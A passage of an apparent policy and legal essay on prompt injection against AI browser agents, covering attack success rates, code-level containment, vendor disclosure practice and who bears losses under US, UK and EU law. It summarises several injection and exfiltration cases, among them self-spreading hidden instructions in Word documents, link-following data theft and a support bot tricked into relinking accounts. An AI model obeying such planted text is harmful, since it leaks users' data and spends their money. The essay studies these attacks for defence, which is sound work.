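The assumption that attempts are independent fails in several ways. When an attacker repeats attempts at the same scenarios, the chance of at least one success usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes tests in which single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. With independent attempts, the success rate after 15 tries would have been about 38%, but it was 20.0%. As in Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, the successes probably cluster in a few easy scenarios, so an attacker who has failed many times is likely facing a hard one.

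Attackers who learn from each failure push the other way, since their later attempts are better than their first.

A failure that affects one user can also affect many others, because millions of people use copies of the same model. Different products can share a weakness as well. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that one technique worked on all six tools LayerX tested, and that most of the companies behind those tools hadn't yet fixed the problem.

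This changes how the hijacks are spread over time, but not the average of 200 a week. If hijacks were independent, nearly every week would have between 160 and 240. Suppose instead that no attack works in 99 weeks out of 100, and that in the remaining week someone finds one that works every time and puts it on all 20,000 hostile pages. That week has 20,000 hijacks and the other 99 have none, which still averages 200 a week.

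### Hijacks that do no harm

David C's view is roughly that language models will always make errors, but that those errors don't have to cause harm. He calls the models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary program code to limit what they can do. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's review couldn't open the user's inbox, because the stranger has no access to it.

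*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by Willison, quotes a research paper with a similar rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The rule would protect the inbox, but it would also prevent an agent that picked earbuds because of their reviews from buying them on its own. The user would have to approve the purchase, and how well this protects them depends on how carefully they check it.

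Safeguards written in code can also have gaps. Anthropic used one similar to OpenAI's Safe Url, which allowed Claude's page-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026 Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic has since closed the gap. A fix like this blocks the route completely, whereas further training only makes a model less likely to take it.

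Suppose that limits in code prevent 19 out of 20 hijacks from doing harm (another invented figure). The 200 hijacks a week would harm only ten people. But an attacker who knew the limits would aim for whatever the agent could still do, such as putting a different item in the basket, so a larger share of hijacks would do harm. The most an attacker could gain is a better measure of containment. With the single-payment card, that would be £80, however clever the attack was.

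### No successful attacks

The sceptical argument is decisive if "reliably safe" means that no attack ever succeeds. Willison applies something like this standard to products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, calling that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep trying until they find an attack that the product misses. When Anthropic launched its browser extension in August 2025, 11.2% of its test attacks still got past the safeguards. Willison called that rate "catastrophic" and doubted that it was wise to release such agents without completely reliable protection.

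No test could show that an agent meets this standard. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, a tester would need to see about three million attacks all fail, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

Code can rule out particular outcomes completely, though. If an agent has no access to email, a malicious review on a web page can't make it send one. It is therefore reasonable to demand perfection for a narrow promise such as "this agent can't read your messages", but not for everything an agent does.

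### No worse than browsing unaided

A less demanding standard is to compare the agent with its user. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. About $6.6 billion of this came from investment fraud, which has little to do with the errands people give a browser agent. The closest category to the earbuds purchase is non-payment and non-delivery, which covers buyers whose goods never arrive and sellers who are never paid. Victims reported losing about $785 million this way, or roughly $2.30 per US resident.

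If each of the 10,400 yearly hijacks in the earlier example cost its victim $500, the total would be $5.2 million, or 26 cents for each of the 20 million users. That is about a ninth of the FBI figure. Someone whose agent did all their shopping and avoided an eighth of the ordinary fraud would lose slightly less on average than without it. If the agent bought from fake shops more often than the user would have, they would lose more to ordinary fraud as well as to hijacks. These inputs are invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the example only shows how to make the comparison.

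The comparison also has problems that better figures wouldn't solve. Many victims never report a fraud, so the human baseline is too low. Criminals have had decades to refine scams aimed at people, whereas attacks on agents are new and may improve quickly. Measuring losses in dollars leaves out stolen messages and addresses.

The biggest difference is that one flaw can affect every copy of an agent at once, whereas a scammer usually has to persuade each victim separately. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, each of which could spread them further. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix but still has none that covers every attack of this kind. So even if agents had lower average losses than people for years, one flaw could still cause a disaster within a week.

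### No worse than a careful human assistant

In December 2025, OpenAI said it wanted users to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". In March 2026, it said it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person can, though such a model may not always be practical or affordable.

This standard is attractive because people already trust hired assistants with their cards and calendars, even though they know a clever fraudster could fool one. Researchers could also check whether agents meet it by extending a test such as *ScamWorld*. They could give agents and hired assistants the same errands, add some hostile reviews, and compare the losses.

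Even if an AI agent and a human assistant caused the same average losses, they wouldn't be equally trustworthy, because agents can fail in ways that no careful person would. In mid-2026, hackers asked Meta's AI support bot to link other people's Instagram accounts to the hackers' own email addresses, and it did. Willison thought the trick too simple to count as prompt injection. One employee might make the same mistake, but colleagues probably wouldn't repeat it for everyone who asked. Attackers can also practise on a copy of an agent, which they can't do with a person.

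### Losses rare enough to insure and refund

Banks tolerate some card fraud because they can predict its cost and repay customers. By the same standard, an agent would be safe enough if hijacks were rare enough, and the losses small enough, for someone to repay users in full. At 26 cents per user per year, this would cost very little.

Linked failures make this harder. With the invented figures, an insurer would pay out $100,000 in an average week, but $10 million in a week when one attack worked on all 20,000 hostile pages. Spending caps would limit the size of each claim, and a company that could switch off its agents within an hour would limit the number. Insurers would probably want both before offering cheap cover.

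Payment can't undo the disclosure of someone's address or medical history, so a standard based on compensation works only for financial losses. A sensible test of reliability would therefore require capped and refundable losses for purchases, and strict limits in code for private data. Current agents could come close to meeting that test on narrow tasks, but they are much further from it when they work across many signed-in accounts.

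### What experts think now

Many disagreements among experts are about which standard to apply. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it was optimistic about reducing the risk over time. The Decoder, a news site about AI, called the comparison with scams misleading. It is misleading in at least one respect, because copies of a model share the same weaknesses, while people's weaknesses vary.

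OpenAI's later results are consistent with its statement. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts when it entered attacks directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks hidden in web pages, emails and other outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time.

The NCSC says that the risk will remain and that organisations have to manage it. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites, and he worries that the same pattern will repeat with language models. In June, Ariel Fogel of the software security group OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP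 Researcher Warns*).

Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", even for fairly knowledgeable users, but "may get there in time". Roesner, who led the study with him, calls their safety an open question and blames competition for the rush to release them.

Others think the problem is nearly solved, at least for some products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relies on Anthropic's report of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Anthropic's Cat Wu said of its coding agent, Claude Code, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and an outside company found that none of 720 attempted attacks on it succeeded. Schneier, a security expert, considers prevention impossible in general but says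 that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

In August 2025, Willison expected that agentic browser extensions were "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". By June 2026, he accepted that training had made injections much harder, but he still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. In August, he wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code, but wanted more independent confirmation.

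Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code that he says worked 80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode. The model ran the attacker's code because it misjudged what its own files would do, a weakness that tests of planted instructions don't measure. It never followed an instruction from the attacker's website, so the attack was not a classic prompt injection, as Willison acknowledged.

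## What browser vendors, AI developers and others owe the user

Even a much better browser agent will sometimes lose its user's money or expose their private data. Five parties could prevent some of this harm: the browser vendor, the developer of the AI model, the site operator, the payment provider and the user. One company can fill several roles. Google makes both Chrome and Gemini, and Amazon runs an online shop and sells AI agents.

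### Who can prevent which harm

The browser vendor controls what the agent can reach. It can keep the agent away from sites the task doesn't need and decide whether the agent starts out signed in. It can also fix every copy of the browser at once, so it can protect more people with one change than any other party can. Parker notes that Chrome's automatic updates get fixes to users very quickly.

Model developers can train their models to resist hostile text. They also have the best figures on how often attacks succeed, and customers can't compare agents unless developers publish those figures honestly.

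A site operator knows which parts of a page its customers wrote and can label them. It also designs the checkout, so it can leave the subscription box unticked. But the operator of a fake shop will do neither, so these duties can't prevent variant B of the earbuds purchase.

The payment provider sees little of the page or the user's request, but it can cap an amount, refuse a payee and return money afterwards. In September 2025 the payments company Stripe introduced tokens that let an agent pay only one seller, up to a set amount. That month Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. The record could also settle later arguments about what the user agreed to.

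Only the user knows which earbuds they meant. The user also chooses which accounts to connect, although the vendor decides how easy it is to connect fewer.

### Putting the duty on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party would then have a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

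In the invented example used earlier, 20 million users each gave an agent ten tasks a week and lost an average of 26 cents a year to hijacks. Spending one extra minute checking each task would take each user almost nine hours a year, worth about $87 at $10 an hour. If the vendor could instead halve the number of hijacks for $2 million a year, it would spend 10 cents per user and save each user an average of 13 cents. On these figures, the vendor should be the one to prevent hijacks.

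By contrast, a ten-second look at each order before payment takes about $1.44 worth of time a year for someone who buys one item a week. The check would pay for itself if it stopped one unwanted $80 order every 55 years. The user is the cheapest party to do the checking, but the vendor has to make the agent stop and show the order. The principle therefore works better for deciding who takes which precautions than for blaming one party for a whole loss.

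If people always got their money back, some would probably connect every account and approve every request. Bearing a small share of the loss gives them a reason to take care, but the threat of a larger loss may not make them much more attentive. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study approved a dangerous command, though they had little of their own at stake.

The principle could also overload small sites. A shop with two employees can't check the labels on every review and every third-party script. But many small shops run on software from a few large suppliers, such as Shopify, and a supplier could label the reviews in all its customers' shops with one update. So the duty to label should fall mainly on the supplier, and the shop should be responsible for choices it makes itself, such as ticking the subscription box.

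Some precautions pose a harder problem because they need two parties. Labels, for example, work only if sites supply them and agents use them. If the law put the whole duty on one side, the other would have no reason to do its part. Companies also know their own costs better than regulators do, and may exaggerate them.

### How the companies have behaved

Google has described Chrome's protections in detail, including one it had not finished building. Parker also explains how Google tests them. Automated systems build hostile sites and try to derail the agent. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, through social media posts or ads, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as stolen money. It uses the attack success rates to check its engineering changes, but Parker's article gives no figures. Anthropic has published detailed rates for its browser agent, including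 unflattering ones.

Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws, through bug bounties. Google pays up to $20,000 for a serious flaw that breaks the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). These rewards cover software flaws in general, not just those in agents.

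An attack could be worth far more to a criminal than a bounty. In the earlier example, the single injection that worked on every hostile page would bring in $10 million. Bounties still help, because many researchers would never sell an attack to a thief, and a reward gives them a reason to spend weeks looking for one. OpenAI pays more for a high-quality report and values a reliable demonstration, which suits an ordinary software bug better than an injection that works one time in twenty.

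Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the vendors of the seven agentic browsers in their University of Washington study more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and OpenAI declined the report. According to the university, Perplexity also declined it, and Firefox and Anthropic did not respond. The project page omits Perplexity and lists Firefox both as declining and as not responding, so the first mention of Firefox is probably a mistake for Perplexity.

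The report was declined because the researchers did not have a complete, working injection attack, though the published paper includes one against OpenAI's Atlas. This is a poor reason, because the study's main finding was about how much a hijacked agent could reach, which remains a flaw even if no known injection works today. A vendor that waits for a working attack will fix the flaw only when users are already at risk. Anthropic's silence is also disappointing, because the researchers warned users most strongly about its extension. Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and its browser did fairly well in it.

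Other researchers had similar experiences. Trail of Bits did not name the products in its January 2026 report because the affected vendors had declined to coordinate the disclosure. In August the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five agentic products, including Claude in Chrome, Gemini and Comet, and some vendors declined to fix the flaws, according to Callahan in the news site Forkast. A refusal may be reasonable if the vendor thinks an attack is unrealistic or already covered, but outsiders can't judge that unless the vendor explains its decision.

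### What vendors ask of users

When Anthropic released its browser extension to testers in 2025, it told them in its help pages that they remained responsible for everything Claude did on their behalf, including purchases and messages. OpenAI's general terms that year limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months.

Critics argue that such warnings pass the risk to the person least able to manage it. When Atlas launched in October 2025, Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. The complaint is fair, because people use an agent so that they don't have to watch it.

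Some advice to users is still reasonable, such as not connecting an inbox for a shopping task, which takes only a few seconds to follow. Advice to use the agent only on trusted sites is much less useful, as variant A shows. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also tell users to proceed with caution, but they address most of their recommendations to developers, who can change how the agent and browser work together.

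### Amazon v. Perplexity and a site's right to refuse an agent

A site operator might want to block agents to protect its customers, or to keep customers looking at its own recommendations and advertisements. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the leading case on whether an operator may block agents.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet's agent went there anyway, and Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in the header that browsers send to websites. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. According to the JOLT Digest, an online publication of a Harvard law journal, the court distinguished sharply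 between the user's consent and Amazon's, and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, cancelled that order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) explains that the CFAA punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The agent, he writes, is a tool, not a person. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never connect to Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

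Amazon's reading of the law could also have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access, which the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the agent might not pick the best price or product and that it created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce those risks.

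The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that the ruling covers agents running on the shopper's own machine. A remote agent connects to the shop from its maker's computers, so a court could well decide that the maker is gaining access.

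The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September. Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that unauthorised agents broke the conditions they had accepted as customers.

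So for now a US site can refuse an agent by blocking it and enforcing its own terms, but in those nine states it probably can't use hacking law against the maker of an agent that runs on the user's machine. If agents identified themselves, this would be fairer in one way, because a shop could give them pages with labelled reviews. But the shop could also block them more easily for commercial reasons. Amazon, for example, complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

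### Whether a hijacked payment counts as unauthorised

Banks must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. These rules predate browser agents, and courts don't appear to have decided how they apply to payments made by a hijacked agent.

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and bank accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen card promptly loses at most $50, even if they were careless. A separate law limits the loss on a credit card to $50.

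The customer's best argument is that the attacker started the payment and used the agent as a tool, much as a thief might use malware on the customer's computer. The bank could point to an exception for people the customer has given their card to, and compare the agent to a relative who borrows the card and spends more than agreed. In that case, the customer normally bears the loss until they tell the bank to stop accepting the relative's transfers.

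The comparison is weak because Regulation E refers to a person or an organisation, and software is neither. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning could help the bank in another way: if an agent is only its user's tool, as in the Amazon case, a court might decide that the user started the payment. That conclusion follows fairly easily when the agent makes a mistake on its own, but it is less convincing when a stranger has taken control of the agent.

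Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with their bank. The bank has to prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most £35 of the loss, unless they were grossly negligent with their security details, in which case they can lose the whole amount. EU rules are similar, with a €50 limit. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 to replace them, but they still apply.

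UK and EU banks must also check the customer's identity for many online payments, often through an app that shows the amount and the payee. If the user approved £79 to the shop in that app, they would struggle to argue that they hadn't consented. Banks can skip this check for some small or low-risk payments, and the user's case is stronger when the bank has skipped it.

### Liability for a defective agent

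The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A product can be defective because of poor cybersecurity or a missing update. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as an attacker, exploits the defect, and the manufacturer can't exclude that liability in its terms.

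The directive helps only some victims of hijacked agents, because it covers only certain kinds of damage: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. A manufacturer could therefore be liable if its agent deleted someone's family photos, but not if the agent paid a fake shop or leaked an inbox. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

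Victims of a leak in the EU or UK may have a better claim under data protection law, which requires companies to secure personal data and lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a breach doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the company must show its measures were appropriate. A vendor that had published its design and attack rates could offer them as evidence.

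Contract law may help users who lose money. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that supplies a paid service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty. A user could argue that the business breached this duty if its agent skipped an obvious check on a shop. Courts would first have to decide whether an agent is a service or digital content, because different rules apply to digital content.

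The US has no general federal law on liability for AI agents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might help a shop or a stranger harmed by an agent. But the draft may not cover the most common victims, users who lose money through their own agents, because they may not count as third parties.

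### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in the US. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry is not specifically about browsing, and the FTC has not announced any finding.

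Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A vendor might argue that users could have avoided a hijack by following the advice on its help pages. But if that advice is to watch every step, the FTC could reply that no reasonable person uses an agent that way. If a company advertised protection that its own tests contradicted, a deception case would be simpler than an unfairness case.

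The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. Under it, a business is responsible for what its agent does, as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance mainly covers agents used by shops rather than shoppers, but a company that sells agents to the public also has customers, and it can't mislead them about what the agent will do. Since April 2025 the authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

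### Who would pay for the earbuds

The table gives the most likely result if the user paid by card and complained promptly.

| Loss | United States | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| A: stolen messages | The user | The user, unless the vendor's security was inadequate |
| A: different item | The user, if the shop refuses a return | The shop refunds a return, and the user may pay postage |
| B: fake shop | The card issuer or the shop's bank | Usually the shop's bank, through the card network |
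| C: unwanted subscription | The shop, if someone enforces the rules | The shop |
| D: wrong model | The user, if the shop refuses a return | The shop refunds a return, and the user may pay postage |

In variant A, payment law doesn't help with the stolen messages, because no money moved. If the review led the agent to put a different item in the basket, the honest shop delivered what the agent ordered. UK and EU shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. A shop may refuse opened earbuds on hygiene grounds, so it is safer to leave them sealed. US shoppers have no such general right and depend on the shop's return policy.

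In variant B, the user or their agent meant to pay the fake shop, so a bank will probably treat the payment as authorised. A US credit card customer can dispute the charge because the goods never arrived. In the UK, a credit card company shares liability with the seller only for items costing more than £100, so a user buying earbuds under £80 would have to rely on a chargeback, a refund under the card network's rules. Paying by bank transfer could be worse, because UK banks must reimburse many victims of transfer scams but can deduct up to £100 from each claim, which could leave the user with nothing. If the fake shop later used the card details for other purchases, those payments would be unauthorised and the bank would normally refund them.

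Variant C has the clearest answer. Under EU and UK law, a shopper is entitled to a refund of an extra charge if the shop obtained consent through a default option that the shopper had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box. It shouldn't matter that an agent left the box ticked. US federal law requires clear terms and express informed consent before a recurring charge, and the FTC doesn't regard a pre-ticked box as consent. However, only the FTC and state authorities can enforce that law, so an individual would have to dispute the charge through their card issuer or rely on a state law. In the US, the EU and the UK, the user first has to notice the charge.

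In variant D, the shop accurately described last year's earbuds and delivered them. Most US states recognise contracts made by software even if nobody reviewed them, so the order is probably binding there. A user who named the exact model has a reasonable complaint against the agent's maker, but suing over £74 would cost more than the earbuds. Unless the shop accepts a return or the agent's maker chooses to pay, the user is left with the wrong pair.
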